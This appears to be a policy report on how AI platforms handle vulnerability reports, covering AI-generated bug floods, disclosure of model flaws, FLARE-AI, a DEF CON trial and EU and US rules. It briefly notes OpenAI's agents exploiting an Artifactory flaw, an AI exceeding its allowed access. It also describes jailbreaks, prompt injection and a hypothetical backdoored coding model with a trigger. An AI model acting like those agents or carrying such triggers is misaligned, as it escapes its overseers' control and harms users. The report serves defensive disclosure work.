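Suppose a vendor receives ten valid reports. It fixes five of the flaws, after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 200 days, and ignores the rest. Its median fix time is 30 days, its mean is 60 days, and it has fixed 50% of the flaws. If it had never fixed the flaw that took 200 days, its median and mean would both be 25 days, so it would look faster even though it had fixed only 40% of the flaws.

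A fix time means little without the share of flaws fixed, and we can interpret that share only if we know how long the vendor had to fix them. The most useful single figure would be the share of valid reports fixed within a set period, such as 90 days.

### Reports sent one at a time and reports sent in bulk

Lbath and colleagues also found that reports led to a fix much more often in programs that choose and check each report carefully than in those that send reports to outside maintainers in bulk.

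| Source of the reports | Flaws reported | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI bug finder | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI bug finder | 62 | 58% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated tests built into a project's own workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| syzbot, automated tests of the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | 2,118 | 24% |
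| Anthropic, reports reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, on HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so how the reports were sent can't explain the whole difference. Age could matter a lot. The Project Zero figure dates from February 2022, when its newest reports were already a few weeks old and many were over a year old. The Patch the Planet and Anthropic figures date from November 2026, and maintainers may still fix many of the remaining flaws.

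OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are the fairest comparison because both are automated and both figures count fixes within 90 days. Both also predate AI bug finding. Their results suggest that maintainers were already leaving many bulk-reported bugs unfixed, and that they are more likely to fix bugs reported through a process their project already uses.

### The flood of 2026

In the first ten months of 2026, CVE issuers published 89,749 records, 2.3 times as many as in the same months of 2025. They published 4,302 in January and 16,949 in October. In each quarter, less than 3% of records named an AI system as the finder, but most records don't name any tool, so the share found by AI is probably much higher.

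According to Lbath and colleagues, catalogue records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. Code owners may have gained the most from AI bug-finding tools so far. Mozilla, Microsoft and the Chrome team have all shipped many times more fixes for their own products than before.

Volunteers have a harder time. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) cites an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight hours to handle. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person 5 to 20 working weeks, even if every report was wrong.

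Several programs stopped paying for reports or stopped accepting them. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed their bug bounty at the end of January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reported that invalid submissions had overwhelmed the project's security team.

In March the Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies had funded since 2012 to reward people for finding flaws in open-source projects, stopped taking new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne giving a different reason from the one in the headline, that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. The program had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers,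 relied on that money to pay people who reported flaws. It still accepted reports but could no longer pay for them.

Google's open-source bounty stopped taking reports of product flaws on 1 October. The pause is narrower than the headline *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) suggests. Google still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning how its open-source code is built and distributed. A separate bounty covers flaws closely linked to its AI products, so people who look for flaws in those products have lost less than those who work on, say, Google's programming language Go. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

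### Are there too many bad reports or too many good ones?

Google and HackerOne described different problems. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Better filtering would help with that, but it wouldn't help a maintainer who has 200 real flaws to fix.

At first, most reports were bad. In 2025, curl's developers confirmed only about one report in twenty as a vulnerability. Bugcrowd, which hosts bug bounties for companies, said its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks and that many submissions contained thin evidence and template text. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* dates the surge to March 2026 and says most of the reports were false alarms or low-quality AI-generated findings.

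The reports then improved, at least for curl. Its developers returned to HackerOne in March without offering a bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that almost every security report now involved AI but that junk was no longer a problem. By April the developers were confirming about 16% of reports, and some of the rest may have described ordinary bugs.

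In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend across 101 open-source projects. They examined 120,918 public bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026. One AI model labelled the reports, a second checked the labels, and people settled disagreements. The share of reports with signs of AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had accepted or rejected, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. The study covers bugs of all kinds, not just security flaws. It also includes only public reports, so it misses security flaws that finders reported privately.

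Money probably explains part of the difference between curl and Google. Google's program paid up to $31,337 for a report, while curl had stopped paying. The Apache Software Foundation saw a similar contrast. By the time it stopped accepting reports from Huntr, which offered bounties, most of the reports it received from all sources were written with AI help, but Huntr's seemed especially "sloppy". Apache's comparison is an impression rather than a count, and AI models were also improving while curl's reports got better. Still, someone who can generate a report in seconds has little to lose by sending it if there is a chance of a reward.

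Other programs show that valid reports can overwhelm maintainers too. By June 2025, companies on HackerOne had judged 72% of XBOW's 886 closed reports to be genuine, but had fixed only 130 of the 1,060 flaws it reported. In 2026, outside firms assessed 1,752 findings from one of Anthropic's models and confirmed 90.6% of them. Maintainers had still fixed only a quarter of the flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside review, and invalid reports can't explain most of the unfixed ones.

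The same may be true of flaws in AI products. Bozdemir (2025), in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them*, reports that valid AI-related reports on HackerOne rose 210% in a year and that fixes weren't keeping up. HackerOne sells services to address this problem, and the percentage increase is hard to interpret without the starting number.

Invalid reports were a more urgent problem than too many valid ones in 2025, and they still are for programs that pay well and accept reports from anyone. A program can discourage invalid reports by asking for proof or cutting rewards. An excess of valid reports is harder to deal with, because somebody has to write, test and release each fix.

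### Are fixes slower or attacks faster?

The increase in reports has not clearly slowed repairs. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time from report to fix. The Zero Day Initiative's median time to fix reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, the highest in the series, but that quarter's data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws. Medians also exclude unfixed flaws, so they could stay steady while a backlog grows.

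Attacks don't seem to have sped up either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws added to the list within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. In demonstrations, though, AI models have turned published fixes into working attacks within hours. Attackers may not yet be using the models widely, or the records may not capture their attacks.

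Even if vendors fix flaws as quickly as before, users could be at greater risk, because an embargo works only if nobody else finds the flaw. One older estimate put the chance of someone else finding a flaw that was being kept secret at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. The Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If it becomes common for several parties to find the same flaw, a fix that takes 100 days will leave users exposed for longer than it did in 2016.

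### What the platforms have changed

Closing a program, as Huntr did, or refusing reports from bounty platforms, as MLflow and Apache do, saves maintainers' time. But it doesn't fix any flaws, and some valid reports will probably get lost.

Others ask finders for better evidence. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub tells researchers who report flaws in its own products to prepare a working proof of concept first, and changes how it rewards low-risk findings. Bugcrowd holds submitters responsible for the accuracy of their reports. Hugging Face's security.txt file sets no comparable conditions, though the company's private bounty may.

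Asking finders to demonstrate a bug is sensible, but nobody has yet measured how well it works. Liu and colleagues found that reports were more likely to be valid when the finder had used AI to reproduce the bug, but not when the finder had used AI to write the report. However, maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated demonstrations, compared with 5.1% of others. A platform could check demonstrations by running them automatically on an isolated machine before a maintainer sees the report.

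Companies that find flaws in bulk can also slow their reporting. In its policy for flaws in other people's software, Anthropic says it aims to send reports at a pace maintainers can absorb, after human review and with a suggested fix where possible. It also aims to share details after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out. Most of the flaws it has reported are still unfixed, so applying those deadlines strictly would make many of them public before a patch existed. The policy allows exceptions, for example when a maintainer is making progress, and Anthropic will probably need them often.

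Paying for fixes would address the shortage more directly. Huntr did this, but in the sample Ayala and colleagues checked, finders earned an average of $56.67 for a report that received a CVE number, while whoever wrote the fix earned $4.95. Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet is a more promising example because maintainers accepted 69% of the patches it submitted. A maintainer who receives a good patch only has to review it, though a bad patch can waste as much time as a bad report.

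AI platforms could also use AI to search their own code before outsiders do, as Mozilla, Microsoft and Chrome's team have done. None of the platforms described so far seems to publish how many valid reports it receives and what share it fixes within 90 days, so outsiders can't tell whether these measures work. Repeating Ayala and Garcia's study may also be difficult, because Huntr could not guarantee access to old open-source reports after October 2026 and advised users to save theirs.

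## Do model flaws that are not software bugs need a disclosure process of their own?

Maintainers usually know what a fix for a software bug would look like, even when they leave the bug unfixed. The fix is less clear when a model misbehaves but the software around it works as intended. CERT/CC has tried to handle such flaws through the same process as other flaws, while some AI researchers have proposed a separate process.

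| Flaw | What happens | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user's prompt gets a model to ignore its safety rules | Retraining, or a filter on prompts and answers |
| Prompt injection | A web page or email contains instructions, and a model that reads it follows them | Limits on what the model can do without the user's approval |
| Hidden trigger | A model behaves normally until it sees a certain phrase, then does something harmful it has learned | Retraining, or a different model |
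| Poisoned training data | An attacker plants examples in the data from which a model learns | Removing the examples and training again |

Attackers can use poisoned data to plant a hidden trigger, so a single report may concern both.

Prompt injection is the easiest of the four to treat as an ordinary vulnerability, because the harm depends on what a product lets the model do. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that a basic chatbot may not be vulnerable, while one with access to email or a calendar needs protection. At the time, Microsoft's AI bounty excluded prompt injections unless they reached another user's privileged information. A finder can demonstrate that kind of breach, and Microsoft can often prevent it by restricting the model's access, without retraining the model. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, and few vendors say they accept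 reports of them.

### Where the usual process breaks down

An engineer who receives a report normally starts by trying to reproduce the flaw, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and might reject a genuine report. She would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A finder can also mislead her, perhaps without meaning to, by reporting the one success from a thousand attempts without mentioning the failures.

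A single bad answer may not be a flaw. Users expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so Cattell and colleagues see little value in reporting one missed message. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is much more useful. They accept that some outputs are so harmful that a single instance counts as a flaw, and that someone has to decide this case by case.

Once the reporter and the vendor agree that a flaw exists, the vendor may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its stated purpose. A later version can bring the flaw back. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, users often can't tell which version they are using, and nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw once the model has changed.

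If a jailbreak works on models from several developers, a coordinator can help, as with a bug in a shared library. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies and may not know who has them.

Software users don't always install patches either, but they usually have one available. Many people fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further for their own purpose. If the original has a flaw, they may have to repeat that training on the corrected weights.

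### Keeping model flaws within existing practice

In 2024, CERT/CC staff published *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. Longpre and colleagues cite it as an extension of existing disclosure practice to AI, based on experience with flaws specific to machine learning.

CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* takes the same approach. This part of its guide began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, and CERT/CC later found that many of them also apply to AI. For example, an AI product may be hard to update because it depends on a particular version of somebody else's model. New vendors in both fields are often surprised to receive a vulnerability report. But CERT/CC admits that it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability means for AI, and it expects disclosure practice to keep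 changing.

Government and academic writers have made similar arguments. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explored what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. Spring later moved to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, where he and Lai described AI as "a type of software system" in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (Dempsey and Grotto) recommends applying existing disclosure policies to poisoned data and other attacks on models.

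Existing disclosure practice has worked for at least one flaw in a model's behaviour. In 2023, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data. They told OpenAI privately and published after the usual 90 days. CERT/CC also counts violations of implicit policies as vulnerabilities, so many other reports about models need no new category.

CVE numbers have been assigned less consistently. Researchers found they could get malicious files past Cylance's antivirus model by adding extra content to them. CERT/CC published a note about the flaw, but it got no CVE number. A flaw in Proofpoint's email filter did get one, because the filter revealed scores that could help an attacker build a copy of its model. Both attacks helped people get past a security product, so it is hard to see why only one flaw got a CVE number.

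CVD is also of little use when there is no attacker. Lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. This harmed their clients, but nobody broke into a system, so a security team would have little reason to accept a report about it.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose covering such cases with a separate process, coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any surprising behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits, which they call its intent and scope. The developer would set these out in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it works.

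The intent section would include claims that people can test. The maker of a malware detector might promise that the detector wrongly flags at most one harmless file in a thousand. The scope section would list known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. If a model has no safety training, the developer could state this in its card and exclude reports of prompt injection.

A finder would submit a set of inputs and outputs and explain how they contradict the card. The developer would first check that the outputs support the claim, then decide whether they violate the card. The developer could also reject the report on statistical grounds, for example because the finder had selected unusual examples.

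The finder could then appeal to an independent panel. The panel could examine confidential data from the developer, which would help when only the developer can check the overall error rate. If the developer or the panel accepted the report, software would keep the examples and test later versions of the model against them. This testing is worth adopting even if the rest of the proposal is not, because it would catch flaws that return after retraining.

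The weak point is that the developer writes the card. A developer can reduce the number of flaws it is answerable for by promising little, and it no longer has to accept reports of a problem once it adds that problem to the list of exclusions. Cattell and colleagues try to limit this with a "common use" clause, which would bring a widespread use of a general-purpose model into scope even if the card didn't mention it. They don't specify how many users would make a use widespread.

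### A trial with 495 hackers

The organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out the idea in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days about OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers had deliberately written a model card that promised too much. Participants earned $7,400 in total.

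Most reports went back to the participants at the first stage of review. The most common problem was that a report demonstrated a well-known type of failure without evidence that it was systematic. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 reward for an interesting single prompt and kept a $500 reward for evidence of a wider problem. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

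One security engineer was frustrated when the judges first refused his single prompts, and again when they stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks. The $50 rewards he earned in between encouraged him to continue until he had learned to produce better evidence, and he won $2,350. This suggests that finders can learn the new standard, though he had judges in the same room to explain it.

Another participant found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The judges accepted the report and changed the model card to say that nobody should use OLMo for legal advice. The model would still give it, so the change protected only people who read the card. Coordinated flaw disclosure should record whether a developer has changed the model or only its documentation.

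The reports also led the judges to an ordinary configuration mistake. OLMo had a separate filter for harmful requests, WildGuard. The organisers had set it up to prompt OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal directly, which made jailbreaks easier. The finders could see only the bad answers, so they couldn't have known that the cause was in the software around the model. This is a good reason to accept reports about behaviour before anyone knows the cause.

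The trial provided little evidence about independent panels because the judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers did, however, help participants make their case.

### From a call for shared reporting to FLARE-AI

In 2025, a large group of AI and security researchers, with Shayne Longpre of MIT as lead author, proposed a third approach in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for standard flaw reports, a safe harbor for researchers and a central place to share reports between companies, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. HackerOne, which co-authored the paper, sells disclosure programs and would benefit if more AI companies set them up.

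The safe harbor matters more for model flaws than for software bugs. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid automated data collection. A finder who wants to prove that a jailbreak works 5% of the time has to run it hundreds of times, which could break those terms.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in June 2026, is a working version of the shared reporting system. It is an open-source website with a form that accepts reports about any AI system. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

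- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form does not accept the report and directs the user to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report concerns a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next. A flaw that could help an attacker but has harmed nobody yet would be a vulnerability.

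The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The optional fields cover details such as steps to reproduce the flaw, statistical evidence and plans for publication. MITRE's AI incident form has 53 fields, and OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven.

FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, which the user can download as JSON or as JSON-LD, a version of JSON that also records how items are related, such as which company makes a model. Other organisations can convert the report into their own formats. For poisoned data and prompt injection, the report includes the kind of information that a CVE record needs.

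Structured data can still be wrong. In a sample report from Longpre and colleagues, a researcher has recovered part of a model's weights by testing it. The report lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to its description, the researcher extracted that part in full from two other OpenAI models. Software that relied only on the system field would miss both of those models, so a person still has to read the description.

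By default, the website doesn't store reports. The user decides whether to send one and chooses from dozens of developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases. The website suggests recipients based on the model and type of flaw. One destination is VINCE, which CERT/CC uses to work on cases with finders and vendors. Experts from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review the reports sent there and, if necessary, contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

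FLARE-AI therefore doesn't replace CVD. It collects a wider range of reports and passes some of them into the existing process.

There is little evidence that the reporting system works. In the summer of 2025, security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found. They complained about unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the developers fixed both. These sessions could show whether people understood the form, but not whether companies would fix more flaws or fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. Neither they nor Carnegie Mellon gives figures for how many people have used the finished system.

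### A hidden trigger in a widely copied model

Suppose a researcher tests an open-weight coding model on 100 tasks. It writes insecure code in three of them, but in 92 when she adds the name of a certain bank to the same prompts. The model's page lists 400 fine-tuned versions by other people, and several companies have built the model into their products.

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, she would write to the developer and include all 200 results, since one insecure program would prove nothing. But she doesn't know whether an outsider poisoned the training data or someone at the developer planted the trigger. If she suspects the developer, she should go to CERT/CC first.

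An honest developer would look for the cause, retrain the model and release new weights. The hub could put a warning on the old version or remove it. The developer or CERT/CC could arrange a CVE record, which would help companies that keep a list of the models they use. But fine-tuned copies may have unrelated names, and somebody has to test each one to find out whether the trigger still works.

The two sides also have to decide whether to publish the trigger. Publishing it would let anyone who can get the bank's name into a prompt make an old copy write insecure code. Publishing it along with the corrected weights still seems better, since whoever planted the trigger already knows it and owners of copies have no other reliable way to test them.

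With FLARE-AI, the researcher would answer that the flaw has caused no known harm but could help an attacker, and the form would classify it as a vulnerability. She would name the model and version, attach her results and say when she planned to publish. She could then send the same report to the developer, the hub and CERT/CC without finding three addresses and filling in three forms.

That would save her time and might bring in CERT/CC weeks earlier. It would also put an unfixed flaw in front of more people, so she should wait until the embargo ends before reporting it to public databases. The developer would still have to retrain the model, and nobody could recall the old copies. FLARE-AI can't identify the fine-tuned versions either. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning as a subject for later work. A hub could do more by asking uploaders which model theirs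 came from and warning the owners of models fine-tuned from the flawed one.

### Would a broad definition bury security teams?

Critics worry that if any unwanted behaviour counts as a flaw, security teams will spend their time on complaints about rude, biased or mistaken answers. The DEF CON trial partly supports this concern. McGregor and colleagues compare assessing each report to a small peer review, and the trial's team, though well staffed, had to change its rules within a day. Some reports required knowledge of law or chemistry, and others depended on what a particular culture considers offensive. Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI also warned that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system.

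Supporters of a broad definition reply that a company can accept all these reports without sending them all to its security team. FLARE-AI's categories let a company route a privacy problem to one team and a harmful answer to another. Google already sends content complaints to a separate channel. McGregor and colleagues recommend quick checks before a full review, rewards mainly for systematic failures, and a reputation system that filters out people who have sent poor reports before. If a company can't judge reports about medical advice, they suggest that it stop supporting that use and train the model to refuse such requests.

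This is a good answer to the complaint about security teams, but somebody still has to read the reports. Large developers can hire people for that, but a volunteer who has released a small open-weight model can't. The volunteer would probably be better off with a short model card and a coordinator who checks reports first.

FLARE-AI could also make the problem worse. The DEF CON judges found they needed evidence of systematic failure, but FLARE-AI makes statistical evidence optional and lets one person send a weak report to many organisations at once. Ten organisations might then each spend an hour on a report that one of them could have rejected. Recipients could prevent much of this duplicated work by requiring results from repeated runs for most reports about a model's behaviour, with an exception for outputs so harmful that a single instance is enough evidence.

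## What do law and official guidance require of these platforms?

AI platforms mostly write their own disclosure rules. Until recently, a company that ignored a vulnerability report might get bad publicity but rarely broke a law. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) changes this for many makers of connected hardware and software. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from mainly voluntary practice to legal duties. The CRA applies to products sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. It has no special rules for model hubs or inference providers.

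### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a vulnerability in one of their products or when a severe incident affects a product's security. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the duty took effect on the date set by the original law. The duty also covers products already on sale.

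From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must have and follow a CVD policy, give finders a contact address, fix vulnerabilities without delay and publish information about those they have fixed.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out what a manufacturer must report about an exploited vulnerability.

| Deadline | Required information |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the exploitation | The manufacturer, the product and a title for the report |
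| 72 hours after learning of it | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what the company has done and users can do |
| 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | A full description, with the severity, the impact and details of the fix |

Severe incidents have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due within a month of the notification. None of these deadlines applies to the repair. The 14-day period doesn't start until the company has a fix or workaround.

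The company files its report once, on a website that ENISA runs. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the report normally goes to ENISA and to the national security team in the country where the company has its main establishment. That team shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this on security grounds. The company must also tell affected users about the flaw, even if a patch isn't ready.

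A finder's private report doesn't trigger the reporting duty, because the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Most of the flaws that researchers reported in Transformers, vLLM and Triton would not have triggered it.

A dispute over a CVE number wouldn't settle whether a manufacturer must report under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness or susceptibility, and a CVE number is optional in the report. If attackers started a new campaign like the one against Ray, a manufacturer would find it hard to justify not reporting just because it considered the missing login a design choice.

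It is less clear whether the reporting duty applies when an AI agent exploits a flaw without its developer intending an attack. OpenAI's agents did this with Artifactory before the duty began. In a future case, a vendor might argue that the duty doesn't apply because there was no malicious actor. The vendor should still report the flaw, because the authorities can't warn other users if they don't know about it.

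### Which AI platforms and files the Act covers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software supplied as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free to download. It excludes open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise.

| Case | Likely position under the CRA |
|---|---|
| An inference library that a company sells | Covered, with all the duties of a manufacturer |
| A free library kept by a company | Covered if the company monetises it |
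| A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use | Lighter duties as an "open-source software steward" |
| A hosted service | Covered if it is part of a product that needs it to work; otherwise mostly outside |
| A model file that a stranger uploads for free | Usually outside |

Transformers, Hugging Face's free library, is the hardest case. A company may be monetising free software if it charges more for support than the support costs to provide, or if it uses the software as a platform for selling other services. Hugging Face gives Transformers away but sells storage, computing and business accounts to people who use its hub. A regulator could see the library as part of that business. Hugging Face could answer that people can run Transformers on their own machines without buying anything. The European Commission adopted guidance on the CRA in July 2026 that covers open-source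 software, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out that the guidance isn't legally binding.

A steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and vLLM, probably qualifies. Stewards must have a security policy, and they must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they are involved in developing the software.

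ENISA has been unclear about when stewards must start reporting. Its *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) mentions them alongside manufacturers without a separate date, while its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says they will report "once applicable". The second wording fits the law better, because the stewards' duty comes from Article 24, which applies from December 2027 according to the dates listed by ComplexDiscovery.

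Whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers a hosted service depends on whether a product needs that service to work. For example, if an inference provider sells a desktop program that can't work without sending prompts to servers the provider designed, the CRA covers both the program and the servers. If customers only use a website, the CRA probably doesn't apply. Another EU law, NIS2, may then require the provider to report significant incidents, because it covers most medium-sized and large cloud companies.

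Storing other people's software on an open repository doesn't by itself make a hub responsible for it under the CRA. A file that contains only weights may not count as software, which the law defines as computer code. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to malicious uploads because it requires hosting services to let people report illegal content and to tell uploaders why their content was removed. But neither law clearly requires a hub to warn people who have already downloaded a malicious file, which was the main problem in the GGUF case.

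From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must also report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could help open-source AI projects such as vLLM, because companies that build on them would have to send back their fixes.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce the CRA. Manufacturers that break its main duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while stewards are exempt from fines. The articles on fines apply only from December 2027, so it is doubtful whether authorities can fine a company for missing a reporting deadline before then.

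No clear public evidence shows that the CRA has changed how any AI platform handles reports. Hugging Face's security.txt file still had no link to a disclosure policy in the month the reporting duty began. The company may be preparing privately, and the duty to have a policy does not begin for another year.

### Two international standards

Under ISO/IEC 29147, a vendor should publish a way to report flaws, acknowledge reports, keep the finder informed and release advisories that help users act. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work on those reports, from checking them to dealing with any problems after a fix is out.

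The ISO standards are voluntary and no one enforces them, although a customer can require them in a contract. They don't set a fixed deadline for repairs. Following them would help a company prepare for the CRA but wouldn't prove that it complied, because only European standards adopted for that purpose create a legal presumption of compliance. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the ISO standards have changed any AI platform's practice, since a company can follow them without saying so.

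### The 2026 guide from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is free and more specific. CISA wrote it with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Japanese, Dutch and British cybersecurity bodies, and published it on 15 July. It is meant for online service providers as well as software makers, so it suits hubs and inference providers even if they distribute no software.

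The guide recommends a public disclosure policy open to everyone, a wide scope for testing, a safe harbor, and time frames for repair and publication. A company should acknowledge reports within a set period, such as two or three business days. It should issue CVE numbers for flaws, whether its own staff or outsiders find them, and let people read its advisories without logging in.

Langfuse does well by these standards in usually acknowledging reports within two days, but falls short by offering no safe harbor. The guide also warns against blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes. Hugging Face's brief release note about CVE-2026-4372 gave users far less information than the guide recommends. The guide allows for different expectations of open-source maintainers.

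Some of its advice would work badly for AI platforms that copied it unchanged. Its examples of activities to prohibit include introducing malware into a system and accessing a system repeatedly. Those rules could forbid both Wiz's test of Hugging Face's containers and any attempt to measure how often a jailbreak works. An AI platform should allow both within clear limits, for example on the finder's own account and with a harmless payload.

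Many hosted services and unmonetised projects fall outside the CRA, and its duty to maintain a disclosure policy hasn't started yet. The guide also overstates the law when it says that every supplier operating in the EU must maintain such a policy.

Companies do not have to follow the guide, which NSA (2026) presents as a set of recommendations. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires disclosure policies, but only from US federal agencies. No AI platform appears to have announced a change in response to the guide.

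### Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse

The US government has also set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities that AI tools find. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told the Treasury to work with CISA, the NSA and others to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports.

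Gold Eagle is mainly for flaws found by AI, which are not necessarily flaws in AI. A report of a Transformers bug found by an AI tool would fit, but a jailbreak that a person discovered by hand would fit much less well and is better suited to FLARE-AI.

In August, CISA added software that checks incoming reports and looks for duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements then open cases in VINCE, the platform that FLARE-AI can also send reports to (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programs, so a finder can still write directly to the vendor.

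Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw, though removing duplicates would save maintainers time. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) predicts an early focus on banks and other financial institutions. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) names Anthropic as an expected participant and notes that the government had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. That protection matters because the NSA both defends American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones, and it could use unfixed flaws to do the latter.

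Companies also need to check their legal position before they share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits when they do, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. No model hub or inference provider seems to have changed its reporting rules because of Gold Eagle.

### Legal protection for researchers

In the US, the main legal risk for a finder comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind the courts or prevent a company from suing.

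The risk depends heavily on the kind of test. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that misusing information a person is allowed to reach does not by itself count as exceeding authorised access. A finder who tries jailbreaks through her own account is therefore probably safer than one who reaches another customer's prompts. The provider could still close her account or claim that she broke its terms of service.

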